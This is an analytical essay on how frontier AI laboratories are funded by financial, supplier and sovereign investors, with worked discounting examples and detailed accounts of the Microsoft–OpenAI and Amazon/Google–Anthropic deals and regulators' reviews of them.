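# Sovereign, strategic and vendor capital in the frontier AI race

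## The kinds of investor and what each wants back

Frontier laboratories train the most capable general AI models. Google and Meta run theirs inside businesses that already earn large profits from advertising. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, started without such income and have paid for much of their growth with investors' money. That money has come from ordinary financial investors, cloud companies and chipmakers that sell to the laboratories, the Japanese holding company SoftBank, and funds owned by Gulf states.

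Investors in the second group may want something besides a good return on their shares. A cloud company may want a large customer, and a government may want access to a technology that its own companies cannot build. The central question about this kind of money is whether these aims would lead investors to keep funding the laboratories after a purely financial investor had stopped, which might let the laboratories compete for longer.

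### Why laboratories need outside money

A laboratory's largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power it needs to train its models and run them for customers. Anthropic spent $8.95bn on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3bn, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The company made its first operating profit in the second quarter, though it lost money over the half-year.

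OpenAI is much further from paying its own way. It expects to spend $45bn more cash than it takes in during 2026, about 80% above its earlier forecast, as The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, adds that the company expects to burn another $40bn in 2027, even if revenue triples to about $105bn. In the summer, OpenAI told investors that it would burn $278bn between 2026 and 2030 and spend about $856bn on compute. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) reports that the $122bn OpenAI raised in March would run out in 2028. Borrowing is a poor substitute for selling shares, because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies and lenders charge it more as a result.

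Even a laboratory with cash on hand needs more, because it has to commit to computing capacity years ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator thezvi reports from the company's pre-listing prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141bn and had $131bn on hand, but had committed to roughly $800bn of compute. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41bn, so Anthropic's cash would have paid for three.

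### Four kinds of funder

A return-seeking investor, such as a venture fund, mutual fund or public shareholder, is one judged only by the financial return on its stake. Such investors react quickly to prices and news. In early October 2026 prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares valued the company at up to $2tn. They lowered this to between $1.4tn and $1.5tn after a company briefing on its finances, and some were considering $1.1tn after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic listed two weeks later at about $1.5tn, so the caution did not last, but it shows how far a general fall in the market can move these investors.

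Suppliers are the second kind of investor. They are a type of strategic investor, a company that also expects its stake to help its own business through sales, market share or access to technology. The most important suppliers are the chipmaker Nvidia and the hyperscalers (the largest cloud providers), chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, but they also rent computing power to it, resell its models and offer competing models of their own.

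A strategic investor does not have to sell anything to the laboratory it invests in. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing chips, put €1.3bn into the French laboratory Mistral in September 2025 and received about 11% of it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that ASML also got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee and a long-term collaboration on using AI models across ASML's products, research and operations. Because Mistral does not buy ASML's machines, any gain to ASML beyond the value of its shares has to come from better products or from early knowledge of where the technology is going.

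SoftBank's shareholders want a financial return, as other investors do, but their return depends to an unusual degree on one laboratory and one man's judgement. Masayoshi Son, who founded SoftBank and still runs it, has committed a very large part of the company's resources to OpenAI. Some of that money is borrowed, and the lenders can ask for repayment at a bad time for SoftBank.

A sovereign investor is a fund or company that a state owns or directs. Examples include MGX of Abu Dhabi, which holds stakes in rival laboratories, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Their mandates vary widely, so state ownership alone is little guide to what a fund wants back. Some state funds save oil income for later generations and answer for their returns much as a pension fund does, while others are instructed to build up industries at home.

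### When the seller pays the buyer

Suppliers that invest in AI labs are practising vendor financing, in which a seller lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts. Circular financing is a narrower term for cases where the customer spends the supplier's money on the supplier's products. A guarantee on a customer's lease is vendor financing even if the supplier never provides any cash. It is also circular, in a looser sense, when it lets the customer borrow money to buy from the supplier.

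Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described both forms in a speech on 16 November 2026, which *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes at length. Barr said hyperscalers and chipmakers had made equity investments totalling over $100bn in laboratories and cloud start-ups. He called these sums a relatively small share of the investors' balance sheets but "critical" for the recipients. He also counted guarantees on the resale value of chips and data centres as an indirect form of circular financing, because they help customers borrow.

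Larger totals in circulation need careful reading because they combine different kinds of commitment. The Fed estimates that large technology companies have more than $3tn in obligations that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets, but most of this is not support for laboratories. It includes energy contracts and ordinary data-centre leases. Mint (2026) reports that guarantees and contract commitments made up over $2tn of the total, and leases that had not yet begun made up almost $1tn. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) similarly notes that the "circular web" of over $800bn added up by analysts and journalists mixes signed contracts with announcements and letters of intent.

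### The investment rule

A single rule covers all four kinds of funder. An investor funds a laboratory if the expected payoff, discounted at the investor's required return, plus the strategic benefit, is at least the cost:

P / (1 + r)^T + S ≥ C

Here C is the cost of the stake, P is the payoff the investor expects, and T is the number of years until the payoff arrives. The required return, r, is the lowest yearly return at which the investor will put up money. The strategic benefit, S, is the value in today's money of whatever the investor gains from the stake apart from its return.

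In a hypothetical case, a stake costs $10bn and everyone expects it to pay $14bn in five years. That $14bn can be an average of very unequal outcomes, such as a one-in-five chance of $70bn and a four-in-five chance of nothing. An investor with a required return of 15% values the stake at about $7.0bn today ($14bn ÷ 1.15⁵) and refuses. An investor with the same required return accepts if the stake also brings it a strategic benefit worth at least about $3.0bn. An investor that requires only 5% also accepts, because it values the stake at about $11.0bn without any strategic benefit.

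| Investor | Required return | Strategic benefit | Value today of $14bn in five years | Smallest expected payoff it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-seeking fund | 15% | none | $7.0bn | $20.1bn |
| Supplier | 15% | about $3.0bn | $7.0bn | about $14bn |
| Investor with a low required return | 5% | none | $11.0bn | $12.8bn |

A supplier usually has to make the $3.0bn from profit on sales that would not have happened without the investment. A chipmaker that keeps half of every sale as profit would need about $6bn of such sales. If the laboratory would have bought the same chips with someone else's money, the sales add nothing to the strategic benefit, however large they are.

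*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that spending discipline "disappears entirely" when the investor is also the vendor, because heavy spending on compute brings in revenue and helps justify the next, higher valuation. This seems to go too far. Suppose a supplier pays $10bn for a stake in a laboratory, which spends the whole sum on the supplier's products. At a 50% margin, the supplier earns $5bn in profit, so the stake has in effect cost it $5bn. That discount would lead suppliers to accept many deals they would otherwise refuse, but they could still lose the remaining $5bn. The discount is also smaller if some of the sales would have happened anyway.

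### Three reasons for staying longer

Investors repeat this calculation whenever a laboratory asks for more money. Suppose that two years later the laboratory in the example has fallen behind its plan and wants another $5bn, which would add $6bn to the payoff three years after that. The first $10bn is already spent, so it should not count. Discounted at 15% a year, the extra $6bn is worth about $3.9bn, less than the $5bn it would require, so the return-seeking fund stops investing. Another investor might continue for any of three separate reasons.

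One is a lower required return. At a required return of 5%, the extra payoff is worth about $5.2bn, which is enough. An investor that accepts a lower return should pay more than others for the same shares in any company, including companies that give it no contracts or technology. A low realised return would be weak evidence of this, since an investor that requires a high return can also be unlucky.

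An investor may also want a strategic benefit. A supplier that requires a 15% return will still put in the $5bn if the laboratory's extra orders bring it at least $1.1bn of profit. Such a supplier will probably keep investing even if its shares in the laboratory fall in value, provided that the laboratory keeps buying, and lose interest once the laboratory moves its business to a competitor, even if the shares are rising.

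The last reason is a longer horizon or weaker accountability for losses, which are easy to confuse because both lead an investor to stay in after bad news. A venture fund normally has to return money to its backers after about ten years, so a payoff in year fifteen is of little use to it, whereas a state fund may have no such deadline. An investor with a long horizon holds on when prices fall but cuts its spending when the long-run forecast worsens. Managers who answer to nobody for losses may instead pay the $5bn, even though the expected return is below what they require, simply to avoid admitting that the first $10bn was a mistake. The signs of this would be new money after a worse forecast, no dismissals, and a change of course only when the leadership changes or the cash runs out.

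Optimism can look like any of these. Suppose an investor requires a 15% return and expects the original stake to pay $25bn, while others expect $14bn. It values the stake at about $12.4bn and buys it for the return alone. Outsiders rarely see an investor's private forecast, so a bold purchase is weak evidence of a low required return or a hidden benefit. The investor's behavior after its forecast has visibly failed is better evidence.

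### Racing faster and racing longer

Racing means spending on AI development at a pace that depends on what rivals do rather than on what the spending earns. *Mint's 2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* argues that scarce capital and local opposition to data centres could be good news for the large cloud companies, because both would act as "arms control", forcing all the companies to spend less. That makes sense only if each company would be better off spending less but cannot risk doing so alone.

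Racing is hard to tell apart from good business, though. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that Anthropic's prospectus called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive and said that new models bring in usage and revenue. A laboratory that matches a rival's release may be protecting sales that repay the cost of doing so. A clearer sign of racing is that a laboratory would prefer a slower pace but will not adopt it alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, but thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

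Outside capital can make a race faster without making it last longer. A laboratory with $60bn in cash that burns $20bn a year can continue for three years. If an investor gives it another $30bn and it keeps to its old pace, it lasts four and a half years, and the investor has prolonged the race. If it raises its spending to $30bn a year, it still lasts three years but moves faster. At $45bn a year it would run out after two, sooner than it would have without the investment, unless the faster spending had brought in customers or new investors by then.

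The evidence is mixed on which of these effects supplier money has. According to Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, the Fed thinks that circular financing could allow the largest companies to absorb losses in a downturn, which would help laboratories to keep going. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* predicts the opposite. It argues that the Western build-out depends on confidence to sustain share prices, debt markets and circular commitments, so disappointing demand would cut off the money and force companies to cut back just as competition grew. Much depends on how much money the suppliers have at that point. Their reserves are large, but Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the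 first time. Suppliers that have to borrow for their own data centres are less able to support their customers.

### The main doubt

Strategic and sovereign capital may keep laboratories racing after return-seeking investors would have stopped. The main reason to doubt this is that strategic and profit motives can lead to the same investment. In the invented case, all three investors accept once the expected payoff passes about $20.1bn. The supplier still gets its strategic benefit, but that benefit no longer changes its decision.

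Anthropic's listing in November 2026 looks like a case of this kind. The company sold $81bn of shares to the public at $83 each and, separately, $26bn at the same price to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) noted that several of the seven could also gain if Anthropic's growth raised demand for their chips and cloud services. Public shareholders, who invested about three times as much, had no such prospect. They bought amid growing worry about an AI bubble, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

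The comparison is imperfect. The suppliers paid the same price for slightly less, because their shares generally carry no votes. Google and AMD, which together bought $12.5bn of the $26bn, were also meeting earlier commitments. More important, suppliers had already supported Anthropic for years before the public bought in. That strategic money may be part of the reason return-seeking investors found the company attractive in 2026.

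Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reported that Barr left open the possibility that the boom will continue and customers will use all the capacity now under construction. In that case, return-seeking investors would have had good reason to fund the race themselves. The type of investor matters only when the payoff falls between the lowest that a strategic or sovereign investor will accept and the higher minimum that a return-seeking fund demands, roughly $13bn to $20bn in the example. OpenAI may be nearer to that range than Anthropic. Dina reported that at the start of December 2026 OpenAI was still trying to close a scaled-back $20bn round at a $1.25tn valuation and had given investors more time to decide.

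## Microsoft and OpenAI: an investment paid in cloud computing

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019. It owns part of the company, rents computing power to it through its cloud service Azure, takes a share of its revenue and sells products built on its models. OpenAI took part of Microsoft's investment as Azure credits, which cost Microsoft less than cash whenever the computers would otherwise have been idle.

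### The agreements from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft first invested $1bn in a profit-making arm that OpenAI had just set up. Until then, OpenAI had been a non-profit research laboratory. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, the deal made Microsoft the only company that could supply OpenAI's technology to businesses, and Azure the only cloud OpenAI could run on. It also capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap went to the non-profit.

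A cap makes a stake less attractive to anyone who wants only a financial return. If a cap cut the possible $70bn payoff in the earlier example to $40bn, with the odds still one in five, the expected payoff would fall from $14bn to $8bn, which is worth about $4.0bn today at a required return of 15%. The investor would then need about $6.0bn of strategic benefit to justify the $10bn cost, twice as much as without the cap.

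Microsoft put in more money in 2021 and announced a much larger investment in January 2023, which press reports put at $10bn. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft gives its total commitment as $13.0bn, of which it had paid $11.9bn. It does not break this down into cash and Azure credits. Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10bn, and that a significant portion of the funding was cloud computing.

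The two companies rewrote the deal in October 2025, after almost a year of difficult negotiations. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and dropped its profit cap. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135bn. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250bn of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts before other providers (its right of first refusal).

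In another amendment in April 2026, Microsoft lost its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology but stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue (Microsoft, 2026). The new terms also use fixed dates, whereas the old ones depended on when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| Term | Original deal | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
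|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can buy computing | Azure only, until January 2025 | Any provider, with $250bn more promised to Azure | Any provider, with Azure as the primary partner |
| Where OpenAI can sell its models | Azure only for business customers | Azure only for access by outside software, any cloud for other products | Any cloud, with new products normally on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
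| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Yes | Until an expert panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |

Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24% by the end of September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that OpenAI raised about $11bn in early November at a valuation of $1.25tn. At that price Microsoft's shares would be worth around $300bn, about 25 times what it has paid in. Few purely financial investments of this size have done as well. A financial investor might still have rejected the terms in 2019, when the laboratory was small and its profits were capped.

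### How computing power is exchanged for shares

Suppose a cloud company gives a laboratory $1bn of credits in return for $1bn of shares. In the simplest accounting treatment, the cloud company records the shares as an investment and the $1bn of computing it owes as an obligation. As the laboratory uses the servers, the company reduces the obligation and books the same amount as revenue. If supplying the computing costs it $400m, it reports a gross profit of $600m without having received any cash.

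Meanwhile, the laboratory is losing money. An investor that has significant influence over a company but does not control it normally uses the equity method, recording its share of the company's profit or loss and adjusting the value of its stake to match. That share appears below operating profit, so a reader who looks only at the cloud division sees the extra sales to the laboratory but not the laboratory's losses.

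Microsoft reports a single figure for its revenue from OpenAI, covering both cloud services and the revenue share. It was $24.1bn in the year to June 2026 and $10bn in the following quarter. That quarter's figure was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

Infobae reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. OpenAI's forecasts imply revenue of about $35bn in 2026, so a 20% share would average less than $2bn a quarter. Most of the $10bn is therefore probably payment for cloud services.

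Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* puts OpenAI at about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales and argues that Microsoft finances part of them. That was fair for the early years, but Microsoft's financing now explains very little of the revenue. Microsoft had paid in $11.6bn by the end of September 2025, according to the filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, and $11.9bn nine months later. The extra $0.3bn cannot account for much of $24.1bn in sales. OpenAI now pays Microsoft mainly with money from customers and other investors, including SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia.

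Credits are less useful to a laboratory than cash because it can spend them only with the provider that issued them. It cannot use them to pay researchers, buy chips, license data or repay loans, so a laboratory funded mostly with credits still needs cash from someone else. Credits can also be worth less than their face value. If another cloud company would do a dollar's worth of the provider's work for 80 cents, a dollar of credits saves the laboratory only 80 cents. Switching providers also becomes more expensive as the laboratory builds more software around one cloud.

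### What a dollar of credits costs the provider

The cost to the provider depends on what it would otherwise have done with the computers. Let c be the marginal cost of supplying a dollar's worth of computing, and d the share of that capacity that the provider could have sold to someone else at full price. The provider pays c to supply the laboratory. On the share d it also loses the profit it would have made from another customer, which is 1 − c for each dollar. The effective cost of a dollar of credits is therefore:

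c + d(1 − c)

If c is 0.4, a dollar of credits costs the provider 40 cents when the capacity would otherwise have been idle, 70 cents when half of it would have sold, and a dollar when all of it would have sold.

This can decide whether an investment goes ahead. Without a cap, the $10bn stake in the earlier example was worth only about $7.0bn to an investor that required a 15% return. A supplier that pays for the stake with $10bn of credits, at an effective cost of 70 cents per dollar, also spends $7.0bn, so it roughly breaks even. The $3.0bn it saves and the profit on the additional sales that the investment brings are the same strategic benefit, so they should be counted only once.

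Microsoft does not publish c, the marginal cost per dollar of sales, for AI computing. It told investors that its cloud business as a whole had a gross margin of 67% in the last quarter of 2025, which implies an average cost of about 33 cents per dollar of sales. That average includes office software, which is probably cheaper to supply than AI computing. The marginal cost also depends on whether the provider already owns the chips, in which case it pays only for things like power and maintenance, or has to buy them for the laboratory.

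In 2019 few other customers wanted to rent the very large clusters of chips that OpenAI needed, so d was probably low. But c included the price of new machines, because Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI rather than using up spare servers. It unveiled the supercomputer in May 2020.

By 2023, ChatGPT had set off a rush for AI chips, and Microsoft's annual report that July listed them among the supplies its data centres depended on. Other customers would probably have rented much of the capacity that went to OpenAI, which brings the cost of a dollar of credits closer to a dollar. But some of those customers had come to Azure for OpenAI's models and would not have been there without the partnership. That lowers d, but nobody outside Microsoft can say by how much.

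In 2026 d was probably close to one. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports that Azure's revenue grew 48% in the September quarter even though outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Further credits would have cost Microsoft about as much as cash, but it had only $1.1bn left to pay in, and OpenAI was by then a paying customer.

If demand for AI fell, d in the formula would fall with it, and c would fall too, because the supplier would already own the chips. Credits would then cost the supplier least when financial investors were least willing to provide cash. This is a good reason to expect a cloud company to support a laboratory for longer than a fund would. The support would have limits, since OpenAI would still need cash for its staff and its contracts with other providers. Microsoft might also prefer to use the idle machines for its own models, which it has been free to develop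 up to and beyond AGI since October 2025.

Microsoft could lose a lot if OpenAI became unable to pay. OpenAI owed it $7.2bn at the end of September 2026, or about 66 days of sales to OpenAI at that quarter's rate. That is slightly longer than the 30 to 60 days Microsoft generally allows, but may only reflect how quickly sales were rising. The larger risk is in contracts for future sales. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625bn of contracted future revenue in January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. That is about $280bn. Without that revenue, Microsoft would have to find other customers for any capacity it had built to serve those contracts.

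### Recorded losses and the reaction of shareholders

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduced Microsoft's pre-tax profit by $1.5bn in the year to June 2024 and by $4.8bn the following year, then added $6.5bn in the year to June 2026. The net gain over the three years was about $0.2bn. The $4.8bn loss was only about 4% of Microsoft's pre-tax profit that year, so the company could afford losses that could have ruined a smaller investor.

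The gain in 2026 came mainly from OpenAI's restructuring rather than from any profit at OpenAI. An investor can record a dilution gain when a company issues new shares at a high price, because a smaller percentage of a company with more assets can be worth more than the investor's original stake. Microsoft received no cash from the gain.

Microsoft calculates its share of OpenAI's losses using a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value, not as a fixed percentage. The calculation is based on how much Microsoft would receive if OpenAI shut down and paid out its assets at the values in its accounts. If that amount falls from $8bn to $5bn over a quarter and Microsoft has put in no new money, Microsoft records a loss of $3bn. Windows Central reported that OpenAI might have lost $11.5bn in the September quarter of 2025. Dividing Microsoft's $3.1bn loss by its 27% stake gives that figure,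 but this calculation is not valid under the method Microsoft uses, and the $3.1bn is an after-tax figure.

Microsoft also would not have to report a large loss if OpenAI lost half its market value. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft valued all its equity-method investments together at $12.0bn on its books, although its OpenAI shares alone would have sold for many times that. Microsoft's managers would therefore be under less pressure to explain such a fall than those of a fund that has to report its holdings at market prices.

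Microsoft's shares fell after some of its results, but it is hard to tell how much OpenAI contributed. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock falls on AI spending concerns and lack of clarity* (2025) reports that they fell almost 4% in late trading in October 2025, after Microsoft disclosed the $3.1bn loss and said it would raise capital spending again. Three months later they fell nearly 5%, even though OpenAI had added $7.6bn to net income. An analyst quoted in Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026) thought the fall reflected concern about spending on chips and data centres. Shareholders seem to have cared more about that spending than about gains or losses on the OpenAI stake.

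The amendment of April 2026 is a clearer test because the news concerned only the partnership. Microsoft's shares fell about 3%, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it fits the view that shareholders had valued Microsoft's exclusive rights as well as its stake in OpenAI.

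### Letting OpenAI buy capacity elsewhere

OpenAI's demand for computing outgrew what Microsoft could supply. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's computing with a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right nine months later. OpenAI turned to Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave during 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. It also joined Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, a data-centre project with a planned cost of $500bn. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that by the April 2026 amendment OpenAI also had agreements with Amazon's cloud business.

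Microsoft had good financial reasons to let OpenAI get computing from other companies. Microsoft's spending on property and equipment rose from $64.6bn in the year to June 2025 to $115.9bn a year later, and supplying all of OpenAI's needs would have cost much more. Microsoft also kept its stake in OpenAI and its share of OpenAI's revenue, so it could profit from OpenAI's growth even when other companies supplied the computing.

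The arrival of other suppliers matters more to the race between laboratories than Microsoft's caution. Under the original deal, OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build. Once OpenAI could buy elsewhere, other suppliers could provide the capacity that Microsoft would not. But OpenAI still depended on Microsoft. In a document for investors in its record funding round, it said that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". A spokesperson told CNBC, which had seen the document, that this was a standard legal disclosure.

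### What regulators found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI alongside Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 it ordered the five companies to hand over information, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff published their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a year later.

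The staff found that, besides shares, the cloud companies received rights to some of the laboratories' revenue and, to varying degrees, consultation rights and some control and exclusivity. The contracts also required the laboratories to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. In return, the laboratories got money and discounted computing.

The report raised three concerns about competition. The partnerships could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. They could make it more expensive for the laboratories to change cloud provider. They could also give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors did not have. The staff presented these as risks to watch and did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

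The spending requirements matter most for the pace of the race. A laboratory that must spend its investment on computing cannot save the money for a bad year. The requirement is likely to speed up the laboratory's work without, by itself, helping it survive longer.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the same three partnerships counted as mergers and decided that none qualified for a full review. In September 2024 it found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. Two months later it found that Google's partnership with Anthropic had not given Google material influence, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers.

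The Microsoft case took longer, and the CMA announced its decision in March 2025. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not reached the next level, effective control of the company's policy. It reached this conclusion partly because OpenAI depended less on Microsoft for computing after the changes of January 2025. The CMA added that its decision was about whether it had the power to investigate, and did not mean that the partnership raised no concerns.

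## Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Google, which are rivals in cloud computing, have both funded Anthropic since 2023, the year it launched Claude. OpenAI, by contrast, was tied to Microsoft alone in its early commercial years.

Most of the terms became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a company must publish in the US before selling shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results and total commitments, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Another on 17 November disclosed how much of the company Amazon and Google would own.

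### Money, shares and votes

Amazon invested its first $8bn in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. In the second quarter of 2026 it bought $10bn of non-voting preferred stock, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, bringing its total to $18bn. Google had invested about $23bn by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Microsoft followed later, agreeing in November 2025 to invest up to $5bn, while Anthropic promised to buy $30bn of computing from Azure, as Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported.

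| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested before the listing | About $18bn | About $23bn | Up to $5bn agreed |
| Bought at the listing | Nothing | $10bn | A small part of the $26bn private sale |
| Still promised, with conditions | Up to $15bn | Up to $10bn | None reported |
| Cap on ownership | 12% | 14.99% | None reported |
| Share of issued stock after the listing | 14.7% | 13.7% | Under 5% |
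| Least that Anthropic must spend with it | $110bn by April 2036 | $114.5bn by July 2033 | $44.9bn by May 2033 |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no votes. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), these convert to ordinary voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon also has no board seat and no right to send an observer. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders therefore cannot vote to change its pace or its management, and any influence they have must come through their contracts.

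Each company can waive its own ownership cap, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic. They may be more useful to the investors. Newsquawk notes that non-voting stock has historically kept such deals outside formal merger review, and a smaller stake probably also helps avoid it.

### Conflicting figures for Amazon

Reports of how much Amazon has invested in Anthropic range from $13bn to $18.6bn, mostly because they date from different times. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5bn immediately and up to $20bn later, on top of its earlier $8bn, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That brought its total to $13bn, with up to $20bn to come. The next month Anthropic raised a large funding round that included $5bn Amazon had already committed, according to Anthropic's announcement, which the Singaporean state fund GIC also published. Amazon had then paid $18bn, with up to $15bn to come.

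Both versions add up to $33bn. The $15bn is almost certainly what remains of the $20bn, although Mint's *Explained* and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* list the two side by side, as if Amazon had promised both. None of the reported investments accounts for the extra $0.6bn in the $18.6bn figure.

Infobae dates Google's $10bn investment in Anthropic to 2024, whereas Fortune (2026) places it in April 2026, as the first part of a promise of up to $40bn. The later date fits the registration statement better. Google had paid $23bn and still had $20bn to pay, a total of $43bn. Subtracting the $40bn promise leaves about $3bn for its investments before 2026, which is too little to include a $10bn investment in 2024.

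Amazon's percentage stake varies more, because the reports count different shares and divide them by different totals.

| Figure | What it counts as Amazon's | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| About 9% | Preferred stock held in October 2026 | All shares, including those that options and notes could create |
| About 20% | The same stock plus all its convertible notes | The same total |
| 14.7% | 1.92bn shares held after the listing | About 13.1bn shares actually issued |
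| 23.8% | 3.48bn shares, if Amazon converted every note | Issued shares plus the new ones, about 14.6bn |

The investment platform INDmoney uses a different method to get almost 20%, dividing the $190.4bn at which Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings in June by Anthropic's $965bn valuation at the time.

The 12% is a ceiling on Amazon's stake. Amazon's 14.7% probably doesn't breach it, because the contract likely measures the cap against a wider share count. If every option and note became stock, Anthropic would have about 18bn shares, and Amazon's 1.92bn would be under 11% of them.

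Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon chose not to waive the cap, so it left many of its notes unconverted. Amazon loses very little by this, because the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, and so gain value almost exactly as shares do. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would also normally have a lender's claim on the money in those notes, ahead of the shareholders.

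### Payments tied to computing

Amazon will provide its remaining $15bn in three tranches of $5bn. Mint and NDTV Profit say that Anthropic must meet computing-capacity milestones to receive each one, but capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reads Amazon's quarterly report as saying that the money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. On that reading, Amazon would be funding Anthropic, its customer, just as Anthropic's bills start to arrive.

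Under either reading, Anthropic gets the money while it is expanding. If it ran into trouble and stopped adding computers, it would struggle to draw the next tranche. The facility also expires in May 2029, thirty months after the listing. It therefore looks poorly suited to supporting Anthropic through a long slump, though it could help pay for faster growth before one.

Anthropic's own commitments are much larger. Its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are take-or-pay, so it must pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. It has committed to spend $110bn on Amazon's services by April 2036 and would owe Amazon any shortfall. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Even if Amazon invests the full $33bn, the money will cover less than a third of what Anthropic has committed to spend with it.

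Reports of the commitments differ mainly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. The minimum was $111bn for Google and $31bn for Microsoft in a draft of the prospectus, according to thezvi, and $114.5bn and $44.9bn in the October filing. The total for all suppliers rose from $895.4bn in the first amendment to $900.9bn in a later one. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half of this is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic expects to pay another $150bn to $175bn under agreements that do not fix an amount.

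Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts reduce what it would save by slowing down. Suppose it must pay for $11bn of computing in a year and its customers need only $7bn of it. Cancelling a training run that would use the other $4bn saves nothing unless Anthropic can sublet the machines. These contracts may therefore do more than the investors' shares to keep Anthropic training at full speed.

That pressure lasts only while Anthropic can pay. The roughly $131bn it held in June and the roughly $105bn it raised for itself at the listing would together cover about half of the payments due by 2030, not counting customer income or other costs. If the money ran out, Amazon would have to choose between enforcing its contract and protecting its stake in Anthropic. Letting Anthropic pay later would keep the laboratory running without a new investment, and an investor with a large stake has more reason to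 agree to that than a supplier without one.

### Leases on Google's chips
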